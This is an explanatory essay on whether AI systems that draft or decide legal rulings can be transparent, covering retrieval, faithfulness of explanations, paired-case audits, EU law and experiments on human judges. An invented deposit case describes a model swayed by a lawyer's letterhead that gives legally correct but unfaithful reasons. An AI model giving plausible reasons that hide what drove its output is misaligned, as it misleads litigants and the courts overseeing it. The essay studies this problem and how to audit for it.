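# Can an AI adjudicator be transparent? Ranked sources, conflicting statutes and the limits of explaining machine rulings

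## What an AI adjudicator is and what it can disclose

An AI adjudicator is a computer system that proposes or decides the outcome of a legal dispute and gives reasons for it, whether or not a human signs the ruling. Current systems are built on language models. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, defines these as AI models that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Such a model can process the papers of a case and produce several pages of fluent legal prose ending in a result.

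The losing party, and any court that hears the appeal, will want to know the basis for that result. Some proposals would have the system disclose the sources it used, the weight it gave each one, the inconsistencies it found in the law, and how it got from there to the outcome. Some of these items can be checked much more fully than others.

### Three roles for the machine

Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, place the possible uses of language models in constitutional cases on a continuum from research assistant to drafting assistant to "ultimate decider". The same scale fits ordinary disputes, and the three most important points on it are finding law for a judge, drafting a ruling that a human signs, and deciding alone.

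A system that finds law looks up and summarises statutes and earlier decisions, and leaves the rest to the judge. Attorneys at the Superior Court in Riverside County, California, use a tool from the company Learned Hand mainly to draft research memos, not rulings, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Lee (2026) reports in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that Quebec judges may similarly use generative AI to locate information within a specified set of sources, but not to assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. Even for research, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises against using AI tools to find new legal material that a judge cannot verify independently.

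A drafting system writes the ruling, and a human revises and signs it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, for example, drafts proposed awards. In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys are testing the Learned Hand tool for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions. Coan and Surden see little new in this, because judges already sign opinions that their clerks drafted. The test, in their view, is whether the judge exercises independent judgment over the instructions and the final text. In KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), Los Angeles County District Attorney Nathan Hochman worries that a machine's tentative ruling could sway judges before they have done their own analysis.

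A system that decides alone issues an outcome no human has reviewed. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, concludes that arbitration awards made this way cannot be enforced under the current US Federal Arbitration Act. Courts that use AI on a very large scale also keep a human formally in charge. The business news outlet Yicai, in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), reports that Shenzhen's courts have used their AI-assisted trial system in over 600,000 cases, and stresses that only a judge can bear responsibility for a judgment.

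Whether software drafts a ruling or decides it depends on what the human does, not on the software's label. A judge who signs every draft unread has let the system decide. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes a court case, LaPaglia v. Valve, in which the plaintiff accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. Coan and Surden expect overloaded courts to drift towards machine decisions in routine matters, at first behind "a fig leaf of independent human judgment". If they are right, readers will often not know whether a machine drafted a ruling or decided it, and the case for disclosure applies to drafts as much as to automatic decisions.

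### From case papers to a draft

A ruling relies on several kinds of legal sources, called authorities. A legislature enacts statutes. A ministry or agency issues regulations under powers that a statute gives it. If a regulation conflicts with a statute, the statute prevails because it ranks higher. A precedent is an earlier court decision on a similar question.

A court must follow binding authorities and may follow persuasive ones. Whether an authority is binding depends on which court is deciding the case. In the United States, as Coan and Surden explain, Supreme Court precedents bind all lower federal courts, a federal court of appeals sets the law for its own region, and the decisions of federal district courts bind no other court. The same appeals decision can therefore be binding in one city and only persuasive in another. Continental European systems have no formal rule of binding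 precedent, but a consistent line of decisions from the higher courts still carries great persuasive weight, according to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025). Linna and Linna add that this area is harder for machines because only the core rule of a binding decision binds, and courts do not mark where that rule ends and their incidental remarks begin.

A language model working from its training alone may get all this wrong, or cite cases that do not exist. Developers therefore add a retrieval step. Search software compares the dispute with a library of statutes and decisions and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input, alongside the case papers and the instructions. The model then writes the draft one word or word fragment at a time, and each choice depends on all the preceding text. Linna and Linna find that retrieval reduces invented content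 without eliminating it. The usual search methods also match passages by similarity of meaning rather than legal relevance, so the input can contain a dozen similar passages but lack the controlling authority. Developers can partly correct for this by ranking results by the authority of the court and by when each version of a law was in force.

### Four possible disclosures

Linna and Linna suggest that transparency might oblige a system to expose, at a minimum, the key legal sources it relied on, the main inferential steps, and any assessment of uncertainty that influenced the outcome. The proposal under examination divides the matter a little differently, into four disclosures:

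- the sources used
- the weight given to each source
- the conflicts found among the sources
- the reasoning that leads from the sources to the outcome

A system can print the sources, weights and conflicts as data. The retrieval software can log every passage it placed in the model's input. If it ranks authorities by a number, it can save that number. If another component flags pairs of provisions that require different outcomes on the same facts, the system can list those pairs. Any of these records may be wrong, and the list of conflicts will omit any that the software missed. But a lawyer can check each entry against the law by looking up the decision, confirming the rank of the court or reading the two provisions side by side. Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, offers this kind of transparency when he tells judges that "you can actually verify it yourself", as quoted by KFI AM 640.

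A list of the sources an AI adjudicator "used" may mean the sources it retrieved or the sources that influenced its ruling. A retrieval log proves that a passage was in the model's input, but not that the passage affected the draft. An authority weight of 0.9 may have moved a decision to the top of the search results, and the model may still have written the same ruling it would have written without it. Listing the sources that influenced the outcome is therefore a claim about how the system reached its ruling, which the retrieval log alone can't establish.

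The reasoning in an AI adjudicator's draft ruling is an assertion, which the model produces by predicting text, as it does the rest of the draft. When the model writes "the claim succeeds because the notice was late", it does not copy the sentence from a record of its own computation, which consists of arithmetic and contains no stated reasons.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, show that a model can generate a lot of reasoning its users never see. They gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it for an assessment and a decision. Each request produced internal reasoning, which OpenAI charges for but does not release; sometimes a short summary of that reasoning; and the written assessment. The internal reasoning averaged between 1,700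 and 3,600 tokens (words or word fragments), depending on the instructions, and the written assessment between about 960 and 1,340. With the plainest instructions, the summary was empty in half the cases. Raina and colleagues scored only the written assessment because they considered the summary at most a compressed and possibly unfaithful digest. Releasing the internal reasoning would help an auditor but would not be conclusive, since the model generated that text too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats step-by-step reasoning as another type of explanation that researchers have to test for accuracy.

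Linna and Linna sketch a different design that narrows the gap. In their system for small consumer claims, the language model only extracts facts, such as dates and amounts, and a conventional program applies coded legal rules to them. The program produces a trace, an ordered list of the rules it applied and the facts each rule used. This trace is a record of the program's actual reasoning, but it begins with the facts the language model supplied, so it doesn't explain why the model recorded one date and not another.

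### Justification and cause

Reasons can justify a decision, by showing that the law and the facts support it, and they can report what caused it. An invented case shows how the justification can differ from the cause.

Suppose a housing statute gives landlords 30 days after a tenancy ends to return the deposit or send an itemised list of deductions. A landlord who misses the deadline loses the right to deduct anything, and a binding appeal decision holds that the deadline has no exceptions. One landlord keeps a €1,200 deposit because of a stained carpet and sends the list on day 41. In its draft ruling, the AI adjudicator orders the landlord to repay the whole sum and correctly cites the statute, the appeal decision and the date on the landlord's letter.

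Now suppose the date did not affect the ruling. The tenant's letter came on a law firm's letterhead, and this model tends to favour whichever side appears to have a lawyer. If the same words had arrived on plain paper, the model would have drafted a ruling for the landlord, discussing the stain and how little harm the delay did. The stated reasons fully justify the ruling for the tenant, but the letterhead caused it. The letterhead is an undisclosed factor, meaning something that changes the outcome but does not appear in the stated reasons.

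*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", from its faithfulness, "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The reasons in the deposit case are plausible and legally correct, but unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another route.

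Language models will probably give plausible explanations whether or not those explanations are faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this tendency to training, and suggests that one common method, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, may work against faithful explanations. Raters can judge how well an explanation reads, but not whether it accurately describes the model's computation.

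A fuller explanation is not a sign of a better decision either. Raina and colleagues had three law students rate how comprehensively GPT-5.4 covered each step of the legal analysis. The average rating was 3.95 out of 5 with plain instructions and 4.45 with instructions written by a legal expert. But the model agreed with the court's actual decisions 82% of the time with the plain instructions and 77% with the expert's. The sample is small, and the difference is one case in 22. Predicting a violation every time would also have scored 77%.

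The tenant in the invented case has no complaint, since the law entitled her to the money. The harm falls on the next tenant with the same facts and no lawyer, and on anyone who read the first ruling and inferred that the system enforces deadlines. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case when legal consequences depend on its faithfulness. An implausible explanation would at least give readers a reason to check it.

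### The paired-case test

An auditor can detect the letterhead's influence by running the case again, but nobody can detect it just by reading the ruling. In a paired-case test, the system decides two versions of a case that differ in one feature, and the auditor sees whether that feature changes the outcome. Here the auditor would submit the papers once with the letterhead and once with the same letter on plain paper. Coan and Surden note that a language model's outputs vary randomly from one run to the next, so the auditor runs each version many times and compares how often the tenant wins. If she wins 95 runs in 100 with the letterhead and 30 in 100 without it, the letterhead has raised her chance of winning by 65 percentage points.

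A second pair tests the ruling's stated reason. The auditor keeps the letterhead and changes the date of the landlord's list from day 41 to day 20, which is within the deadline. Under the law as given, the tenant can no longer argue that the list was late. If she still wins as often as before, lateness did not decide the case.

The test requires no access to the inside of the model, which makes it practical for a court or a litigant but also limits it. Each edit has to change only one thing, which is difficult because rewriting a letter to sound less like a lawyer's changes its tone and perhaps its clarity too. Tests of this kind also have to infer the model's process from its behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes all measures of faithfulness as proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models. According to *On Measuring Faithfulness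 or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), consistent behaviour may only mean that the tester has not yet found the edit that exposes an inconsistency. An auditor who finds that changing the letterhead makes no difference still has to test the tenant's surname, or the order in which the model received the two sides' statements.

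## Deciding what reasons a ruling must give

Anyone who builds or audits an AI adjudicator needs a standard for the reasons it gives. Human judges already have one, the duty to state reasons, which requires them to set out the facts, deal with the parties' arguments and explain how the law leads to the result. The European Court of Human Rights and the Court of Justice of the European Union read this duty into the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, though neither article mentions reasons.

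### How much the duty demands

European law sets a low minimum for the reasons a judgment must give. A judgment has to answer the arguments that could decide the case, but not every argument the parties raise. The necessary detail varies with the type of decision, and an appeal court may sometimes simply endorse the lower court's reasoning. The duty is also formal, in that the European Court of Human Rights checks whether the reasons are adequate, not whether they are correct. Some countries, including Brazil and Mexico, ask for more. In 2008 the Consultative Council of European Judges recommended that reasons be clear, consistent and free from contradictions, but its opinion is not binding and neither European court has adopted it as a standard.

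A language model can easily meet a formal duty to give reasons, because it can write a paragraph on every argument in seconds, regardless of how the result was reached. The duty is valuable partly because a human judge who has to write out her reasons must think them through, and may find that they don't hold. If software writes the reasons, the judgment may look the same even though nobody has done that thinking. *AI for Assisting Judicial Decision-making* (2024), an article in the Australian Law Journal, concludes that AI assistance for judges strains the duty in its current form, and perhaps breaks it.

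A builder also cannot derive a specification from the word "transparency" in a policy document. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares how jurisdictions use AI in their courts and warns that shared terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" create an illusion of agreement.

### What different readers need

The duty to give reasons serves legitimacy, transparency and accountability. Judges are often unelected, and their reasons show that their power over people rests on law rather than personal preference. Reasons also let readers see how the judge reached the outcome, and they expose the judge to criticism and correction.

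The losing party needs to know that the court considered their argument, and whether an appeal is worth the cost. In the deposit case, the landlord needs to read that his list was 11 days late and that the deadline has no exceptions. He then knows that more evidence about the carpet won't help him, and that to win an appeal he would have to dispute the date or the precedent.

An appeal court needs the findings of fact, the legal rule and the step that connects them to be set out separately enough that it can locate a mistake. It can usually review the ruling without knowing what caused the decision, unless the appellant alleges bias.

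The public wants to know how the next case will go and whether courts treat like cases alike. A single ruling can't show either, however well a judge or a machine writes it. Readers can infer a general practice from published reasons only if those reasons influence the outcomes.

### Rulings that rely on a prediction

The duty becomes harder to meet when a judge relies on software that predicts how a person will behave, such as a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Dancy and Zalnieriute (2026), in *AI and Transparency in Judicial Decision Making*, interviewed members of the judiciary and the legal profession, and also drew on case law and real-life examples. They ask four questions:

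- why transparency matters for judicial decisions
- what information judges must communicate to achieve it
- whether that information is accessible
- what to do about any deficit

They find that reliance on predictive AI is not always compatible with transparency, and argue that predictions of behaviour call for a stringent threshold.

Dancy (2023), in *Transparency*, argues that anyone who uses an algorithm to decide how to treat people must know how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error. If the algorithm predicts what a person will do, the user must also know which facts influence the output. Testers can find this out without reading the code. They can measure accuracy across datasets and identify the influential facts by changing the inputs, much as an auditor does in a paired-case test.

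Predictions of behaviour deserve the extra requirement because they may rest on factors a judge would object to. If a program matches DNA samples, a court mainly needs to know how often it is wrong. But a statistically sound risk score can be higher because a defendant's parents separated or his friends have criminal records, which he had little or no chance to avoid. The judge can object to such factors only if she knows about them. The developer of COMPAS, a risk-assessment product that US courts use, treats the software as a trade secret and shows the court and the defendant only the score. A judge can't communicate what the developer withholds, so a court that wants to meet a stringent threshold has to secure access when it buys the tool.

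*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds that risk-assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But even when the average effect is modest, a risk score can make a large difference for some defendants, and they have the most reason to ask about it.

Under UNESCO's guidelines for courts, judges should disclose their use of generative AI and indicate which parts of a text it produced, for instance with quotation marks. This would help readers distinguish the judge's writing from the model's, but it would do little to show whether the judge had her own reasons for agreeing with a long passage the model wrote.

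### General or specific explanations

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, identify three choices in designing explanations for litigants: how specific to make them, how faithful to make them, and whether to give up some accuracy for a system that people can interpret. They regard these as questions of value as well as technique. If litigants challenge machine decisions to correct errors, a good explanation reveals errors. If the chance to challenge a decision also expresses respect for the litigant, that chance matters even when the result stays the same.

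A general explanation describes how a system usually works, including how it processes its inputs, how well it performs and how its developers tested it. ADELE, a pilot system that helps Italian and Bulgarian judges analyse case law and predict outcomes, offers only this kind, because it can't explain how it reached a particular prediction. A specific explanation accounts for one output. INACIA, a Brazilian system, uses a language model to label cases "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" or "inconclusive", and the model is instructed to give supporting reasons for each label.

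Specific explanations are more useful for an appeal than general information about the system. A landlord who learns that a system is right in 93% of deposit cases still doesn't know whether his case is among the other 7%, or what to argue. But some faults are visible only in figures from many cases. For example, a model that favours parties with lawyers can still give each of them a sound specific explanation. A court can also publish general information before a hearing, which lets a party object to the tool before it affects the case.

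A court should supply both kinds of explanation because they address different complaints. The general description adds little work, since it has to be written only once for each version of the system. The specific explanation is harder to get right. INACIA's reasons concern the individual case, but a language model writes them, and they may not be what produced the label.

### Faithful or merely plausible explanations

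Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue against prioritising an algorithm's inner workings, because procedural fairness, trust, contestability and people's ability to plan all depend more on understanding why a decision is correct. Appeals give this argument some support. An appeal court that reviews a point of law asks whether the stated reasons support the result. If they don't, it can overturn the ruling without learning what caused it.

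Faithful explanations are also difficult to produce. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that large neural networks can rely on patterns that people find unintuitive and can behave very differently in similar cases. Methods for explaining these networks may give only an approximation, so a court that insisted on perfect faithfulness could get no explanation at all.

The argument for faithfulness is that a good justification leaves a party nothing to attack, even if something improper decided the case. This matters most where the law leaves a choice, because the more room it leaves, the less a correct justification reveals about the outcome. In the deposit case the statute allowed only one answer. Suppose instead that a court must award "reasonable" compensation for a broken heating system. A model could justify €400 or €900 about equally well, and the tenant's surname might determine which figure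 it writes. Either award would be lawful and come with convincing reasons, but the tenant would not learn from them why she received €400.

A builder can therefore offer the text of a ruling as a justification, provided that the court says so and someone separately tests the system for reliance on undisclosed factors. A builder who presents the same text as an account of how the system decided needs evidence that the account is faithful.

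### Accuracy against interpretability

Some systems are interpretable by design. A person can follow every step of a short set of coded rules or a formula with a few variables. If an opaque model gets more cases right, the court has to decide how much accuracy to give up for interpretability.

If challenges matter because they correct errors, the choice between an opaque system and an interpretable one depends partly on how many errors remain after appeals. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the opaque system makes 40 errors and the interpretable one makes 70. If the parties detect and overturn a tenth of the opaque system's errors, 36 remain. If they overturn half of the interpretable system's errors, because they can follow its reasoning, 35 remain, so the less accurate system gives slightly better final results. But this depends on people appealing, and in a dispute over €200 many won't bother.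 If the parties overturn only 40% of the interpretable system's errors, 42 remain, and the opaque system is better.

Someone who thinks it respects litigants to let them challenge a ruling might accept a few more errors so that every litigant can answer the reasoning used against them, though those who lose because of the errors may disagree.

Using a simple model may sacrifice less accuracy than it seems. In a 1943 study of 162 college freshmen by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin, a formula using only high-school rank and an aptitude test score predicted first-quarter grades slightly better than counsellors who also had interviews and personality tests. The study didn't compare the formula with a modern model, though, and grades are easier to check than rulings. Accuracy in law often means agreement with past decisions, so a system can score well by repeating the courts' mistakes.

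The type of dispute also matters. Coded rules like those Linna and Linna propose for small consumer claims should lose little accuracy when a case depends on dates and amounts. They are much less suited to deciding what is "reasonable", so a court is more likely to face a trade-off between accuracy and transparency in those cases.

### What EU law requires

Two EU regulations give people a right to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people can demand meaningful information about the logic involved when a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a 2025 judgment that Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, the Court of Justice called this "a genuine right to an explanation" and said its main purpose is to enable people to contest the decision. A layperson must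 be able to understand the explanation, so handing over the algorithm is not enough.

The GDPR right does not normally apply when a judge only consults a tool, because the machine has not decided alone. Metikoš and van Domselaar consider the right ill-equipped for courts because most judicial AI assists judges rather than replacing them. However, the EU's data protection authorities count human involvement as genuine only if the person overseeing the decision has the authority and competence to change it. A litigant could argue that the right applies when a judge signs every draft unread, because the judge has left the decision to the machine.

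The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further. Point 8(a) of its Annex III classes as high-risk AI systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. It is unclear whether a system must do both, so the status of a tool that only searches precedents is uncertain. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. A system that drafts judgments for a judge is therefore high-risk, and the Commission gives it as an example on its AI Act service desk. Purely administrative software, such as a program that anonymises judgments, is not high-risk.

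A tool that a judge merely consults can thus fall under the Act, but Article 6(3) exempts a system that does not materially influence the outcome. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists document classification and the supply of regulatory references among the Commission's examples. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies, which gives it considerable leeway. Classification also depends on a system's intended purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot that a judge happens to consult is harder to classify than a product sold to courts.

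The guidelines can't settle these cases conclusively. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, but set no formal timetable for adoption. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Article 86 of the Act gives a person the right to an explanation when someone bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and that decision has legal effects or similarly harms the person's health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover what was decided, in its main points, as well as the "role" that the AI system played in reaching that result. The general public has no such right, and Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already grants the same one. Its wording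 leaves open whether the explanation must cover the system's logic. But the system's "role" is a question of fact, so a court answering a request has to report what the tool did in the case, which a well-argued justification of the result doesn't do.

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Act's first substantive amendment, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date.

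It is less certain when Article 86 takes effect. The article is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk requirements, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change. On that reading, litigants can already invoke the right. But Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so a court might hold that it has no effect until December 2027. A court that uses a high-risk system now would be prudent to keep the records it would need to answer a litigant who invokes the right.

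Article 50 also requires disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, which could include judgments. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, which will probably exempt any judgment that a judge has properly checked. From 2 December 2026, according to the law firm VdA, AI providers must also mark generated content. Such a mark can show that a machine wrote a passage, but not why a party lost.

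### The persuasion test

Volokh (2019) argues in *Chief Justice Robots* that if a system reliably writes opinions that people view as sound, they should accept it as a judge, regardless of how it produces those opinions.

Volokh proposes a competition in which a program and, say, ten average human performers complete the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts evaluates the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. For judges, the criterion is persuasion. The program constructs arguments for the various possible results and chooses the most persuasive. If the panel finds that argument convincing, Volokh reasons, its members have concluded that the result is correct. He applies this test to questions of law and the application of law to facts, treats fact-finding separately, and requires protection against hacking.

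Comparing an AI adjudicator with average judges is sensible, because the alternative is an ordinary court, with its delays and mistakes. Volokh also requires opinions that explain the ruling, so a program that only announced winners would not meet his standard.

But the ruling in the deposit case could pass, because the panel would not see that the letterhead had affected it. Volokh treats machine prejudice as a practical problem to combat, yet a competition that scores opinions one at a time is unlikely to find it. Persuasiveness is also a poor measure for models whose training rewards answers that people prefer. The organisers could partly fix this by adding paired-case tests and failing any program whose rulings change with a legally irrelevant feature. That would mean examining how the program decides, which Volokh wanted to avoid.

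### The objection from missing reasons

Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), rejects AI judges, even ones that never make a mistake. The argument rests on an imaginary "syntax monster" that predicts word for word what a human judge would have written, using only statistical patterns in other texts. Suppose it rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks on what basis. The monster could only answer that certain patterns of characters occur with certain regularity in certain documents. This explains the output but gives Tom no reason to pay. Afrouzi argues that a legal decision needs the right rationale as well as the right result, and that any AI that works by correlation will lack the right rationale, however advanced it becomes.

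The monster's written opinion still contains a reason, because it is identical to the human judge's. If it says that Tom borrowed the money and never repaid it, Tom can check both the fact and the law. But that reason has no connection to the monster's choice of words. For a real system, an auditor can test part of that connection with paired cases, for instance by changing the date of the landlord's list and checking that the outcome changes too.

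Afrouzi could rightly reply that responding to a fact is different from recognising it as a reason. But Tom can't observe whether a human judge recognises a reason either, since he has only the text and the pattern of the court's decisions. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, also deny that a system needs motives to give the explanations the law demands.

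A broader objection, based on the judge's role, is that a text is a judicial opinion only if its author understood the law and applied it. Wittgenstein similarly distinguished following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with one. Judges also need the social skills to establish facts from witnesses, and the ability to choose between competing readings of a text and justify the choice. According to this objection, a machine that produces prose like a judge's would have none of these capacities, and further training would not supply them.

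This objection is convincing for a trial in which the judge must decide whether a witness is lying, but less so for a deposit claim that a court decides from a contract and two letters. When a machine only drafts the ruling, the judge supplies the understanding the machine may lack, provided she studies the draft, checks it against the file and adopts its reasons as her own rather than signing it unread.

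Volokh and Afrouzi compare AI judges with human ones. Volokh asks only that an AI judge match the average human judge, and Afrouzi assumes that a human judge's decision at least has a rationale that aims to justify it. But Afrouzi also mentions that judges seem to give harsher sentences when they haven't had lunch. If that is right, hunger is an undisclosed factor in those sentences, and a standard that prohibited all undisclosed factors would disqualify the human judges too.

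## How far human judges disclose what moves them

Long before anyone ran an experiment, lawyers suspected that judges' written reasons leave out part of what decided the case. If they were right, it is harder to fault an AI adjudicator for the same omission.

### Hunches and written reasons

Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the US Supreme Court, doubted the formalist view that judges apply the law to the facts and record the steps in their written reasons. In Lochner v. New York (1905), the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Holmes dissented, writing that general propositions do not decide concrete cases and that a decision depends on an intuition "more subtle than any articulate major premise". The major premise of a legal argument is its general rule. Lawyers associate Holmes with the phrase "inarticulate major premise",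 meaning a general belief that decides a case without appearing in the opinion. He thought the majority's unstated belief in Lochner was an economic theory that much of the country did not share.

Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote in a 1929 article that after studying all the material he would brood over a case and wait for a hunch, a flash of intuition that connected the question to a decision. He worked out the reasoning afterwards, in the opinion, to justify the hunch to himself and his critics. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, turned this into a general theory in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). He argued that judges mostly work backwards from a tentative conclusion, which owes a good deal to their personality. Both men belonged to legal realism, a movement that opponents caricature as the claim that rulings depend on the judge's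 breakfast, and which holds that psychological, political and social factors influence rulings alongside legal reasons.

Dan Simon, a scholar of law and psychology, later explained how a judge could sincerely write reasons that fit a hunch. In his model, the evidence and arguments in a hard case point both ways at first. As the judge moves towards a decision, supporting evidence comes to look stronger to her and awkward precedents less relevant, until one side seems clearly right. Simon and the psychologist Keith Holyoak observed such shifts when they asked students to rate individual arguments, decide a simulated lawsuit and rate the same arguments again. If judges behave the same way, a judge who writes that the evidence was overwhelming is honestly reporting how it looked to her at the end, but her readers won't learn that it looked balanced at the start, or what swayed her.

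### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

Hutcheson relied on introspection and Simon on students. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, ran what amounts to a paired-case test on real judges. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international war-crimes tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue.

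Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant in their experiment. The precedent either weakly supported or weakly opposed the defendant's position. The defendant was either Borislav Vuković or Ante Horvat, one of whom had a more sympathetic biography, but the difference was legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four combinations and wrote brief reasons. Law professors surveyed about the experiment predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

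The precedent had no detectable effect. The rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points depending on who the defendant was, or about seven judges out of 16 if the groups were roughly equal in size. A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but none mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

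This is direct evidence that factors human judges don't disclose also influence their decisions. The judges may not have known that the biography affected them, so it doesn't show that they concealed anything. The precedent was also deliberately weak, so the result doesn't suggest that judges would ignore a clear ruling from a higher court, like the appeal decision in the deposit case.

Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. This time some judges received a precedent that strongly favoured the defendant, and a computer logged which documents each judge opened. The effect of precedent was still barely detectable. The team's best estimate was that precedent had less effect than the defendant's irrelevant attributes, and at most it had not much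 more. The precedents came from the same court rather than a higher one, which again limits how far the result applies. Judges can also omit legal influences from their reasons. In a version with 48 Chinese judges, precedent did influence the decisions, but the judges did not cite it in their written opinions.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 of the federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and disregarded the defendant's biography. The judges' tendency to respond to the defendant as a person therefore doesn't seem to come from law school.

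### A rule, a standard and a car accident

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, tested whether judges follow the law more closely when it gives them less choice. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an ordinary car accident case. The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. The judge had to decide which state's law applied, and only one state capped the damages.

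Judges in an imaginary Wyoming court had to apply a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. Those in an imaginary South Dakota court had to apply a standard that selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which here was the parties' shared home state. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

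About 77% of the judges followed the applicable law under the rule, but fewer than half did so under the standard, where chance alone would have produced 50%. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman* (Lutzi, 2023) attributes the low figure partly to the tendency of judges who had the standard to apply the place-of-accident rule anyway. The judges did not favour the more sympathetic party, but they leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs under both tests. Many awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require the cap.

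Klerman and Spamann have grown more cautious about these results. In a 2021 working paper they reported fairly strong evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the published abstract they find "at best weak evidence" of it. With 61 judges spread over eight versions of the case, a few different decisions could change the result. A standard also leaves room for disagreement, so a judge in South Dakota who chose the other state's law did not necessarily disobey. The rule leaves much less room, yet judges followed it only 77% of the time, and a court would be unlikely to buy software that applied a clear rule at that rate.

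Sympathy thus had a large effect in the war-crimes appeal and no detectable effect in the accident case. For both human judges and models, an undisclosed factor may matter in one kind of dispute but not in another, so a single experiment can't establish a general rate of disclosure.

### Parole decisions and meal breaks

The best-known evidence about hungry judges comes from parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on two boards that handle about 40% of the country's parole requests. The judges heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger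 and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then left things as they were because it was easier. They had no direct measure of fatigue and could not separate the effect of food from that of rest.

The people on the boards seem not to have noticed the pattern, and even a candid judge cannot disclose an influence she doesn't know about. Danziger and colleagues surveyed 16 board members, including judges, criminologists and social workers. Fifteen thought that a case's place in the order made no difference, and the other believed that prisoners' chances improved as a session went on.

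The result depends on the order of the cases being unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the two were related. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persists after controlling for legal representation. But Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether the decline remained as large.

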